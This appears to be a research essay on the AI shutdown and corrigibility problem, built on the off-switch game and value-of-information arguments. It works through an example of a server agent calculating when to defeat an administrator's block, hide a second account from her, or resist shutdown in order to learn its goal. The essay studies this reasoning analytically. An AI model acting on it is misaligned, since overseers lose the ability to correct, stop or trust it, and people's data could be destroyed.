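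In the server example, before the agent knows whether a block exists, it puts the probability of harm at 5%, and wiping the volume is worth 4.5 units. Suppose it can check for a block first. There is a 14% chance that it finds one and leaves the volume alone, which is worth 0. There is an 85.5% chance that it finds no block and the wipe is harmless, and a 0.5% chance that it finds no block and the wipe is harmful. Checking is therefore worth 0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 100, or about 8.1 units. The agent expects to gain about 3.6 units from finding out whether the designers have restricted it.

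The idea is older than Good's note. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, had already proved that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation. He left the proof in an unpublished note, which later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave a related argument in 1931, which was neglected until Torsell drew attention to it.

An observation is "free" only if making it does not change what the agent can do afterwards or how much it values each outcome. Neth points out that a robot's proposal might change what the human wants, and that the robot might then have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. Δ would not include this effect, because it takes her utility as fixed.

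Neth also doubts that real agents will meet the theorem's other conditions. Good assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some agents that give extra weight to the worst case will turn down free evidence because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so a sensible agent should allow that it might update incorrectly, which can also make it rational to refuse information.

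These are good objections to relying on Good's theorem in general, but they are weaker against Theorem 1. If the human is rational, waiting gives her at least as much utility as acting or switching off, whatever the value of U. The robot can therefore see that waiting is safe without averaging over those values. It will be willing to wait under any decision rule that never prefers an option that is sometimes worse and never better. If pressing the switch stops the robot automatically, it also doesn't have to update correctly afterwards. The objections become serious when the human's answer may be wrong, because waiting can then turn out worse than acting.

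Another difference between the two theorems is that Good's agent makes its own choice after observing, while in the off-switch game the human's choice is final. As Neth notes, a robot that defers cannot carry out the plan after she rejects it. This makes no difference as long as she is rational, because a robot that hears "no" learns that U is negative and would have stopped anyway. It matters a good deal if the robot suspects that she sometimes says no by mistake.

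### A rule already read, and an answer still to come

Good's note also bears on restrictions that are fixed rules. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why people should consider all the evidence they already have. Good replied that such evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting the record is an observation. If consulting it uses no resources, it is worth doing until there is nothing left to learn from it.

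A block on a server is a record in this sense. Before the agent looked, finding out about the block was worth about 3.6 units to it. Seeing the block raises the agent's probability of harm to 32%, and looking at it again gains the agent nothing. The block then restrains the agent only while that probability stays above the break-even point of 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the agent lists the volume's contents, finds nothing that resembles a backup, and revises the probability back down to 5%, defeating the block is worth 4.5 units and obeying it is worth 0. The agent now has a reason to get around the block, even though it has taken full account of the block as evidence.

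Now suppose that the agent can ask the administrator, that she knows whether the volume matters and answers truthfully, and that asking her loses nothing. If there is a 32% chance that the volume matters, there is a 68% chance that she will approve the wipe, which is then worth 10 units, and a 32% chance that she will refuse, which leaves things as they are. Asking is therefore worth 0.68 × 10, or 6.8 units, compared with 0 for obeying the block without asking and about −25 for defeating it. The table shows what happens as other evidence makes the agent more confident that the wipe is harmless.

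| Probability of harm | Defeating the block | Obeying in silence | Asking | Gain from asking (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | −25 | 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 9% | 0 | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 0 | 9.99 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Below the break-even point, an agent will bypass the block unless it can ask the administrator, in which case it will prefer to ask until it is certain. It also has a reason to keep her reachable, since losing contact would leave it with the next best option, which has a lower expected value than asking.

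An off switch is more like the administrator than the block. It is valuable to the robot because the human has not yet decided whether to use it, and a robot that disables it loses what it would have learned from that decision. Theorem 1 applies to this kind of restriction. It gives a robot no reason to respect a rule whose author has nothing further to tell it. Many restrictions on real systems, such as permission boundaries and written policies, are rules of that sort unless they come with some way to ask for an exception. Even for the off switch, the argument is limited, because Δ shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and the proof treats the human as the robot's only source of information about U, a limitation noted in the paper.

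*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines both kinds of evidence in one model. A human first sends the robot a set of stated preferences. In the paper's example, she is making risotto and says she prefers it with 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, and so on for other pairs of amounts. The robot uses these comparisons to estimate her tastes. It then considers a new recipe and must decide whether to use it, stay with her best recipe so far, or let her choose between them. Her stated preferences work like a rule, since the robot has already read them when it decides, whereas her choice between the recipes is still to come. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she is rational and the robot is still at all unsure of her tastes after reading the message, letting her choose is always optimal.

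Whether the robot leaves the choice to the human depends partly on how it represents what it has learned about her tastes. In 1,000 simulated games, the robot learned from 30 preferences that included some random error, and the human's final choice could contain the same kind of error. Robots that kept a probability distribution over her tastes, even a rough one, sometimes left the choice to her. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as a standard neural network would, never did. It had no more information than the others, but it had discarded the uncertainty that would have given it a reason to defer to her.

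### The cost of asking

Questions usually take up the human's time and delay the work. If the agent loses q units by asking, it asks only when Δ is larger than q. Suppose the server agent loses 2 units by asking. At a 32% probability of harm, asking is still worth 4.8 units, much better than obeying without asking. The agent wipes the volume without asking when the probability of harm is below 2%, and leaves it alone without asking when the probability is above 80%.

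A robot with no uncertainty is indifferent between acting and consulting a rational human, because it can already predict her decision. Benavoli and colleagues show that if communicating lowers the robot's utility at all, such a robot never defers to her. They advise people who want to keep their off switch not to penalize the robot for sending messages.

Existing assistants may instead have learned not to check with people when they are uncertain. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages clarifying questions because it rewards answers that get high ratings on their own. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications when they put more effort into reasoning.

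Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that explicitly compares asking the user a question with acting at once. A language model lists several things the user might have meant and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each interpretation, it predicts how the user would answer a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its final action. It then subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if that is still better than acting at once. The researchers prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for this assistant: before the penalty, asking is never worth less than acting at once, provided that the assistant considers enough candidate actions.

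They tested the method on household tasks in which the user had preferences unknown to the assistant. An assistant using the method satisfied between 56% and 59% of these preferences, while one specially trained in when to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new method also did somewhat better than an assistant that always asked. This is useful evidence that the calculation can work outside a two-player game with one number in it. However, another language model simulated the users, and the tasks involved ambiguous requests but no restriction that the assistant could have defeated.

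Another result from the same study is less reassuring for designers who want an agent to ask first. When users could easily correct the assistant after it had acted, it often concluded that a question would add nothing. The server agent would reason the same way if its mistakes were easy to undo. Suppose that wiping a volume that matters loses only 3 units, because the administrator can restore it from a copy. If the probability of harm is still 32%, wiping is worth 0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × 3, or about 5.8 units, and asking is worth 4.8. The agent therefore defeats the block and waits to hear whether anyone objects. It has reason to ask only when the damage would be hard to repair. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have such cases in mind when they propose that an agent should pursue ambitious plans but pause for more information about the reward whenever a plan would destroy its ability to serve other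 objectives later.

### Too much uncertainty

A robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot as uncertain as possible for the sake of safety also makes its proposals worse, because the robot uses its beliefs to decide what to propose.

Suppose a robot can propose one of two jobs, one worth 10 to the human and the other worth −10, and her request points to the right job nine times in ten. If the robot knows how reliable the request is, it chooses the requested job. Acting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and waiting is worth 9, so Δ is 1. Now suppose the designers want more deference and program the robot to treat her requests as noise. It picks a job at random and expects 0 from acting and 5 from waiting, so Δ is 5. Its incentive to leave the switch alone is five times as strong, but the human now gets 5 units on average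 instead of 9, because she has to switch the robot off half the time. If there are ten jobs and only one is good, the robot that follows her request still gets her 9 units on average, while the one that ignores it gets her 1.

The paper's simulations have the same structure. A designer builds a robot for customers whose tastes vary, and each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of what she wants. The designer can make the robot too uncertain by setting its estimate of the noise too high. Customers did best when the robot's uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule gives for the true noise level. Uncertainty above that level strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value customers got. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests that the trade-off would be harder to manage for a general-purpose assistant than for a machine with a few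 functions.

Too little uncertainty also lowers the human's payoff. Take the normal belief from earlier, and suppose that the right standard deviation for a plan with a mean of 1 is 2, and that asking the human reduces her payoff by 0.05 units. A robot with the right belief asks, and she gets about 1.35 units on average. An overconfident robot that puts the standard deviation at 0.5 calculates that her answer is worth only 0.004, so it acts without asking and she gets 1 on average. It also disables the switch if leaving it on would reduce her payoff by more than 0.004, although the switch, correctly calculated, is worth about a hundred times that.

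## When humans err or the agent misunderstands them

Theorem 1 assumes that the human allows every good plan and stops every bad one, and that the robot knows this. Real people sometimes reject plans they would have liked or approve plans they will regret, and they often lack information that the robot has. The robot may also be mistaken about what the human could want. Any of these problems can remove the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone, even while it is still unsure what the human wants.

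### Human error and the robot's uncertainty

Suppose a robot is certain that a plan is worth 1 to the human, and expects her to stop it by mistake 10% of the time. Acting gives her 1 and waiting gives her 0.9 on average, so Δ is −0.1 and the robot disables the switch. More generally, if a robot is certain of the plan's value U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational (Corollary 1 in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues). If U is positive and she lets the plan through with probability π, the robot loses U × (1 − π) by waiting. If U is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, so it loses |U| × π by waiting. With a perfectly rational human, both losses are zero and the robot is merely indifferent.

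The paper's example is an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Most people would agree that it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, since the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. But the corollary depends on how sure the robot is, not on whether it is right. A robot that is certain but wrong will treat a competent adult like the toddler if it thinks she makes any mistakes.

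An agent that is certain what its designers want defeats a fixed rule that blocks it, rather than being indifferent to the rule, as the server agent did when it was sure only speed mattered. However competent it thinks its designers are, it concludes that they made a mistake or wrote the rule for some other case.

Theorem 2 covers a robot that is still unsure, facing a human who makes mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

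Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is a correction, in which the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. If μ is positive, she corrects the robot by stopping the plan. The second term, |μ| × Pr(C), is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. In the first term, π′(U) is the slope of π(U), or how quickly the human becomes more likely to approve a plan as its value rises. This term measures what the robot gains because her corrections fall mainly on bad plans. It is larger when the robot is less sure of U, because she then has more to correct. If her approvals do not become more likely, on average, as plans get better, the robot never gains by waiting.

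Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the theorem to a human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. Benavoli and colleagues use a similar model that is easier to calculate with, in which the human misjudges values by a normally distributed error. Let s be the standard deviation of her error about the plan, and suppose she approves the plan if her estimate of its value is positive. With S = √(σ² + s²), the first term is σ² × φ(μ/S) / S, and for a positive μ the chance of a correction is 1 − Φ(μ/S). The table shows some rounded results for a plan with a mean of 1.

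| Robot's uncertainty σ | Human's error s | Chance that she stops the plan | First term | Second term | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 31% | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 36% | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 41% | 0.35 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2% | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.052 | 0.079 | −0.027 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31% | 0.043 | 0.314 | −0.27 |

In both the first and last rows, the robot expects the human to stop it 31% of the time. In the first row it gains 0.40 by waiting, because she stops only harmful plans. In the last row it loses 0.27 by waiting, because it thinks nearly all her refusals would be mistakes. The less certain robot stops waiting when s reaches about 3.3, and the more certain one stops at about 0.23.

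### Which mistakes matter

Wängberg and colleagues give a test that doesn't need a bell curve. They model an imperfect human as picking the better option with some probability and the worse one otherwise. If that probability depends only on whether the plan is good or bad, the robot needs only the human's chance of deciding correctly in each of those two cases, in addition to the numbers that describe its belief about the plan.

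With G and L standing for the expected gain and the expected loss, as in the proof of Theorem 1, the robot prefers waiting to acting if

(share of harmful plans she stops) / (share of good plans she stops) > G / L

In the server example with a 5% chance of harm, G is 9.5 and L is 5, so the ratio has to exceed 1.9, which was also the break-even ratio for a fixed block. The two tests agree because the agent gains by leaving the decision to the administrator exactly when her refusal would convince it that the wipe is a bad idea. The result therefore applies to fixed rules as well as off switches.

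An administrator who is right nine times out of ten in both cases has a ratio of 9, so the agent asks her. If the chance of harm is only 1%, G / L rises to 9.9, which is above 9, and the agent wipes the volume without asking. If the administrator were perfect, the agent would ask whenever it had any doubt.

Only mistaken refusals give the agent a reason to bypass a human. Suppose the chance of harm is 5% again, and a cautious administrator refuses every harmful wipe but also 60% of harmless ones. Her ratio is about 1.7, so the agent bypasses her. The agent still defers to a lax administrator who approves every harmless wipe and refuses only 40% of the harmful ones, because her rare refusals are always right. Mistakenly approving a harmful wipe is no worse than letting the agent act alone. Designers usually want the people overseeing a powerful system to refuse when in doubt, but that caution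 can lead the agent to bypass them.

Benavoli and colleagues object that a human who sometimes minimizes her own utility is an artificial model, and that the robot in this version never learns her preferences. In their signalling game it does learn them, but the conclusions are similar. If the human makes random errors, a robot that is certain of her preferences never lets her choose, and an unsure one has to compare the expected values of letting her choose and deciding itself. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to an imperfect human but does not guarantee it. The result for robots that are certain requires only that the robot have a single estimate of her preferences, even a wrong one.

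They also consider a human whose errors are not random. She cannot tell two recipes apart if their values to her differ by less than a fixed amount, but she always chooses correctly when the difference is larger. A robot that knows her tastes then has a reason to overrule her only when the difference is below that amount. This is much less worrying than the random case, where a robot that is sure of her tastes overrules her on important decisions too, because she always has some chance of getting them wrong.

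### Agents that would rather not know

In the first of two arguments, Neth claims that an AI agent may not value information as Good's theorem implies it should. Neth drops two of the theorem's assumptions in turn, that the agent maximizes expected utility and that it is certain to update correctly.

An agent might, for example, give extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows this. One version starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. Suppose a robot using this rule has a plan that is 90% likely to be worth 10 and 10% likely to be worth −10. The human stops every bad plan, but also one good plan in six. The robot values acting immediately at −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2.

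If the robot asks, she will say no 25% of the time. After a refusal, the plan would still be 60% likely to be good, but the robot would value it at −10 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.8 and drop it. Asking therefore amounts to a 75% chance of 10, which the robot values at 0.75² × 10, or about 5.6. It prefers to act without hearing her answer, because the answer might lead it to give up a plan that was probably good. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would be willing to hear the answer, but only because it would go ahead even after a refusal.

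The second assumption is also doubtful. Even approximating Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible agent will recognize that, as a physical system, it can malfunction. Neth points out that if an agent has any chance of updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which it does better to refuse free information. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also be averse to free information.

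These arguments apply mainly to an agent that will make its own choice after hearing the human. If the human's refusal automatically stops the agent, giving extra weight to bad outcomes makes the agent more inclined to wait, because a veto prevents losses as well as gains. An agent cannot refuse information from a fixed rule it has already read, but it might avoid checking whether a rule exists, for example by wiping the volume without first looking up the company's deletion policy.

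### Answers that may be misleading

Neth's second argument still assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility and updates exactly, but it drops the assumption that the human's answer always reveals what she prefers. The robot might mishear her, for example, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants.

In the hotel example, the robot Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel, with an average gain of 45 if she would and an average loss of 5 if she wouldn't. Booking at once is worth 40. Suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking is then worth 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5, or 40.5 − 41ε. If ε is above about 1.2%, asking is worth less than booking at once, so Rob books the hotel without asking.

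At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book even if Alice had already said no. After her refusal, Rob would be 84% sure that she disliked the hotel, but the 16% chance of gaining 45 would outweigh the 84% chance of losing 5. Fixed rules have the same weakness, since a block can also be misleading, for instance if a faulty script created it. An agent that is confident enough will conclude that a faulty script is the better explanation for the block.

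Neth accepts that Rob is right to override a human who is probably mistaken, if Rob's prior is reasonable. However, the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Lowering the error rate helps, but for any rate above zero there is a prior confident enough to make the robot act without asking. Designers also cannot safely program the robot to assume that people never send misleading signals, because it would then be bad at any task that requires understanding people. Neth also imagines a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve, and doubts that their answer would be reliable, it goes ahead without asking.

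### What the human cannot see

Even a perfectly rational human who says exactly what she thinks can give the wrong answer if the agent knows something that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that helps a human delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The code for the job is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

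| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the human's decision, she has to decide by the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff is 1. But when the code is legacy, she is wrong every time, since she refuses when running it is worth +3 and approves when it is worth −1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average payoff rises to 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

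Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant always waits for her decision. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. However, giving the human more information can make the assistant less deferential. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. The extra information helps her make better decisions about the other type, but only if she knows she has that type, which the assistant tells her by waiting only in that case.

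In some of the paper's games, adding one message to those the assistant can send also changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. But if it can report everything it has observed, there is again an optimal pair of strategies in which it always waits. In the file example, it would only have to say "legacy" or "modern".

Garber and colleagues count it as a failure when these assistants avoid shutdown, even though the human gains from this on average. They argue that the payoffs in the model may leave out some of what she cares about, so she might want a switch that always works, even if the payoffs are lower. They leave open how often such situations arise outside their examples.

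The problem is probably more common with fixed rules, because people write them before they can see the situations they will cover. An administrator who bans a type of deletion may never have seen the code that the agent has now checked. Fully explaining the rule doesn't solve this, because an agent that has learned everything the administrator knows is in the same position as the assistant that never needs to wait.

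### An error in the agent's reward function

In the cases so far, the agent has been correct about how the human's payoff depends on what she wants. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), Carey (2017) considers what happens if the programmers get this relationship wrong. In Carey's scenario, a robot can do a safe job, worth 1 to the human, or start a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which describes what she wants and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky job is worth either 2 or −50. Once the robot has started it, she can still order a shutdown, which is worth 0.

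In one robot out of ten, somebody has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. This robot scores the risky job at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It has the correct prior for θ, but both values are above 1, so it starts the risky job whatever the human recommends. Both are also above 0, so it carries on when she orders it to shut down. It assumes that she gives a random order less than 1% of the time, and it can explain a shutdown order only as one of these. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, in which case she loses 50. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since she can never get more than 2, no strategy gives her a positive average payoff.

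The faulty robot's uncertainty doesn't help here because the robot is unsure how much good the risky job will do but certain that it will do some. In the terms of Theorem 1, its L is zero. Carey notes that the earlier theorems do not apply because they assume the robot's posterior is correct. A mistake in the prior could have the same effect as the mistake in the reward function.

Carey also tries a robot that is hard-coded to shut down when ordered. The human can order the safe job, then order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky job by a route where shutdown orders can't stop it, it takes that route, and her average payoff is at most 0.

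A sign error would affect a fixed rule at least as badly. If the server agent scored the loss of an important volume at +100 instead of −100, it would value wiping at 14.5 units before it saw the block. The block would still raise its probability that the volume matters from 5% to 32%, but that would raise the value of wiping to about 39. With this error, a better understanding of the block would make the agent favor wiping more strongly.

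Carey mainly argues that a shutdown button is supposed to work when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the prior and the reward function being free of mistakes. This is a serious objection to using uncertainty as the only safeguard. Testing might catch a simple sign error, but some mistakes are harder to detect. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should first follow orders for a while, and act on its own model of the human only if the model predicts those orders well. Carey replies that a robot could pass this test while treating two different actions as one. The server agent's software might record both archiving a volume and wiping it as "free the space". If the administrator archives a volume every week, the agent will predict her orders perfectly, then wipe a volume once it acts on its own model.

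### Telling preferences from mistakes

An agent can learn only a limited amount by observing its designers for longer to correct its model of them, even if they are perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is optimal under two goals, observing it may not be enough to be certain which goal is the true one. Suppose an administrator either wants a volume kept and always blocks wiping it, or does not care and blocks wiping it half the time. If the two are equally likely at first, a block raises the probability that she wants the volume kept from one half to only two thirds.

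The problem is much harder if the agent also has to work out how rational its designers are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short because one such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

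An administrator who always blocks the wiping of old volumes may be competent and want the volumes kept. She may instead want them wiped but always act against her own goals. Or she may have no preference and act out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so the agent can't tell which is right by watching her, no matter how long it watches or in how many situations.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The perverse explanation is almost as short as the competent one, since it only reverses the reward function and the planner. The habit explanation is probably shorter than either, because it describes the behaviour and leaves out the preferences. This part of the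 argument is less formal than the theorem and depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

The agent therefore needs some assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and it cannot get this assumption from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. The earlier calculations all contained one. In the server example, the assumption was that administrators block harmful actions nine times as often as harmless ones. In inverse reward design, it was that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour.

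It may still be possible to infer what people want. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share normative assumptions. Designers could try to build the same assumptions into an agent. But if the designers get those assumptions wrong, the agent may keep misreading both its restrictions and the people who could switch it off, and more evidence of the same kind will not correct it.

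## The objection that deference ends once the agent has learned enough

An agent that defers only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has nothing more to learn, even if its prior is sound and its designers never make mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases his best-known objection to the Berkeley approach on this point, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets it out in full. Designers who rely on uncertainty hope that the agent will accept shutdown because they know more about its goal than it does. Yudkowsky replies that such an agent would do better to stay on, learn what the designers know, and then pursue the goal without them. It can resist shutdown before it has finished learning, as soon as it sees that it will be able to learn.

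### Staying on to learn

Suppose an agent gives a probability of one third to each of three utility functions that its designers might want it to maximize. No single outcome is close to the best under all three. The agent believes the humans know which function is right, at least in the sense that what they would do without the agent scores fairly well under it. The agent starts to maximize the first function, then sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It concludes that the first function is wrong and now gives each of the other two a probability of one half.

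Suppose the two remaining goals are A and B, and the agent would score 10 by pursuing the right one immediately and 0 by pursuing the wrong one. The humans know which goal is right but are less capable, so they would score 6 without the agent.

| Option | Score if the goal is A | Score if the goal is B | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pursue B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Divide the effort equally | 5 | 5 | 5 |
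| Shut down and let the humans take over | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay on, learn the goal, then pursue it | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the agent could not learn any more, it would shut down, because shutting down is worth 6 and guessing is worth 5. With 100 equally likely goals instead of two, its reason to shut down would be even stronger, because a guess would be worth only 0.1. But shutting down looks worse if the agent can find a good compromise between the goals. In Arbital's example, an agent is sure that humans want either paperclips or staples. Filling half the universe with each would probably score better, on average, than anything humans would plausibly do.

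But if the agent can learn, its best option is to avoid shutdown, find out whether the goal is A or B, and pursue that goal. In the table, it loses 1 unit through the delay and scores 9. It doesn't need to be sure of finding the answer. If it expects to identify the right goal with probability q, staying on is worth 10q − 1, which is more than 6 whenever q is above 70%. The argument requires the agent to be much more capable than the humans, because if they would score 9.5 by themselves, the agent would do better to shut down. Yudkowsky therefore presents the problem as one that appears when designers scale their current proposals up to high intelligence.

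This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the robot in the off-switch game can learn only from the human's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their model. They write that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

The size of that incentive depends on how reliable the human is. For the plan with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth 1.40. A robot that disabled the switch and learned the plan's exact value from her old messages would also get 1.40, minus whatever it lost by searching, so it would gain nothing by disabling the switch. But if her errors in judging value have a standard deviation of 2, waiting is worth only about 1.17, and the robot does better to disable the switch if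 it can learn the plan's exact value elsewhere and lose less than 0.23 by searching.

In Yudkowsky's scenario the agent has an incentive to resist shutdown even if the humans never err, because programmers who shut it down lose both its current plan and everything it could have done for them after learning what they want. In the off-switch game, a human who refuses a plan loses only that plan, which she did not want anyway.

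An agent that will not obey a human may still be willing to listen to her. In the hotel example with an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. Neth calls this "cold comfort".

### Why a future update matters now

In the off-switch game, the off switch is safe while the agent is still very unsure of its goal, and this protection fades gradually as the agent learns. If the same robot gets a series of clues about the plan's value, each with an error of standard deviation 2, the standard deviation of its estimate falls from 2 to 0.5 after 15 clues. By then, if the mean is still 1, its incentive to wait has almost disappeared.

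Yudkowsky's agent resists earlier than this, because it compares whole courses of action. In the table, staying on is worth 9 before the agent has looked at any evidence.

This is consistent with a basic rule of probability, that a rational agent cannot predict which way its beliefs will move. If it expected tomorrow's evidence to favour goal A, it should favour A already. Its present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely each is. The agent in the example expects to become certain of A or certain of B, with equal chances, so its average later probability for A is still one half. It can predict that it will settle on one goal and then do better than the humans would, even though it can't predict which goal. Shutting down therefore already looks like a loss of 3 units.

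Yudkowsky also makes a more general argument. If the designers can predict that the agent will want to act without human interference once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently intelligent agent can predict this too, and will behave as if it had already seen it. He thinks human-level reasoning would be enough, and perhaps something less. But the conclusion applies only to decisions that will be the same whatever the agent learns. The agent in the example will want to be running whether the goal is A or B, so it will keep people from using its off switch now. It has no reason to start on A yet, and may be very careful about everything else.

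### The dilemma about human behaviour

Designers might try to prevent this by giving the agent uncertainty that it can't resolve. Yudkowsky argues that this creates a dilemma. Shutting down is worth 6 in the example only because the humans would pursue A if the goal is A and B if the goal is B. An agent that believes this can find out which goal is right by watching what the humans do.

Suppose instead that the agent thinks the humans would behave the same way under either goal, so watching them teaches it nothing about which goal is right. Shutting down can then be worth 6 only if that behaviour scores well under both goals. But then the agent could do the same thing itself and, because it is more capable, might score 8. If the designers make the goal completely independent of human behaviour, it is like the goal in the sealed file, and the agent has no reason to defer.

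Human behaviour informative enough to justify deference is therefore also informative enough to learn from. The dilemma does not establish how quickly the agent can learn, or whether it can learn while resisting. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* showed that an observed action can be consistent with two goals even if the human is perfectly rational. People who are trying to shut an agent down may also stop answering its questions honestly. If this reduced the agent's chance of identifying the right goal to 65%, staying on would be worth 5.5 and the agent would shut down. However, designers could not rely on this if the agent could learn what it needed from existing records.

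### A fixed rule

The objection applies more directly to a fixed rule than to an off switch, because the author of the rule has nothing further to tell the agent. Suppose the server agent has seen the block, which makes wiping the volume worth about −25 units, and then inspects the volume. No program has read from it for two years, and it is labeled with the name of a project that ended long ago. The agent judges that these findings are 20 times as likely if wiping is harmless as if it is harmful. The odds of harm fall from 9:19 to 9:380, a probability of about 2.3%. Defeating the block is now worth 0.977 × 10 − 0.023 × 100, or about +7.5 units.

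The agent reaches the break-even point when the findings favour "harmless" by about 4.7 to 1, so evidence a quarter as strong would have been enough. Designers can raise this threshold by adding restrictions, which makes the agent harder to persuade without changing how it reasons. If there were also an independent written rule against deleting the volume, and it too was nine times as likely in the harmful case, the findings would have to favour "harmless" by about 43 to 1.

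The agent can also look ahead. Suppose it has not yet inspected the volume, and expects a reassuring result 80% of the time if wiping is harmless and 4% of the time if it is harmful. Inspecting the volume, then defeating the block only if the result is reassuring, has an expected value of 0.68 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.32 × 0.04 × 100, or a little over 4 units. The agent obeys the block for now, because defeating it immediately still has an expected value of −25. But if it knows of a second account that could wipe the volume, it has a reason not to tell the administrator, who might close the account and deprive it of those 4 units.

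Designers usually want the opposite. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Nate Soares and colleagues, who first framed the shutdown problem in 2015, wanted agents that tend to repair safety measures when they break. The server agent will not hide the gap if it can easily ask a reliable administrator, because asking is worth 6.8 units. But if asking would lose it 3 units, it does better to inspect the volume alone and keep the second account available.

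### Learning the truth or only becoming confident

Whether the designers should mind the agent defeating the block depends on whether its confidence is justified. Suppose the findings really are 20 times as likely when wiping is harmless as when it is not. Then about 23 of every 1,000 volumes the agent judges this way contain something important. If it wipes them all, the designers gain about 7,500 units overall, and they would have been worse off if it had obeyed the block.

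Now suppose the findings are worthless because volumes under a legal hold look exactly like abandoned ones. About 320 of the 1,000 volumes then contain something important, and the designers lose about 25,000 units. The agent makes the same calculation in both cases, so it cannot detect its mistake from the calculation.

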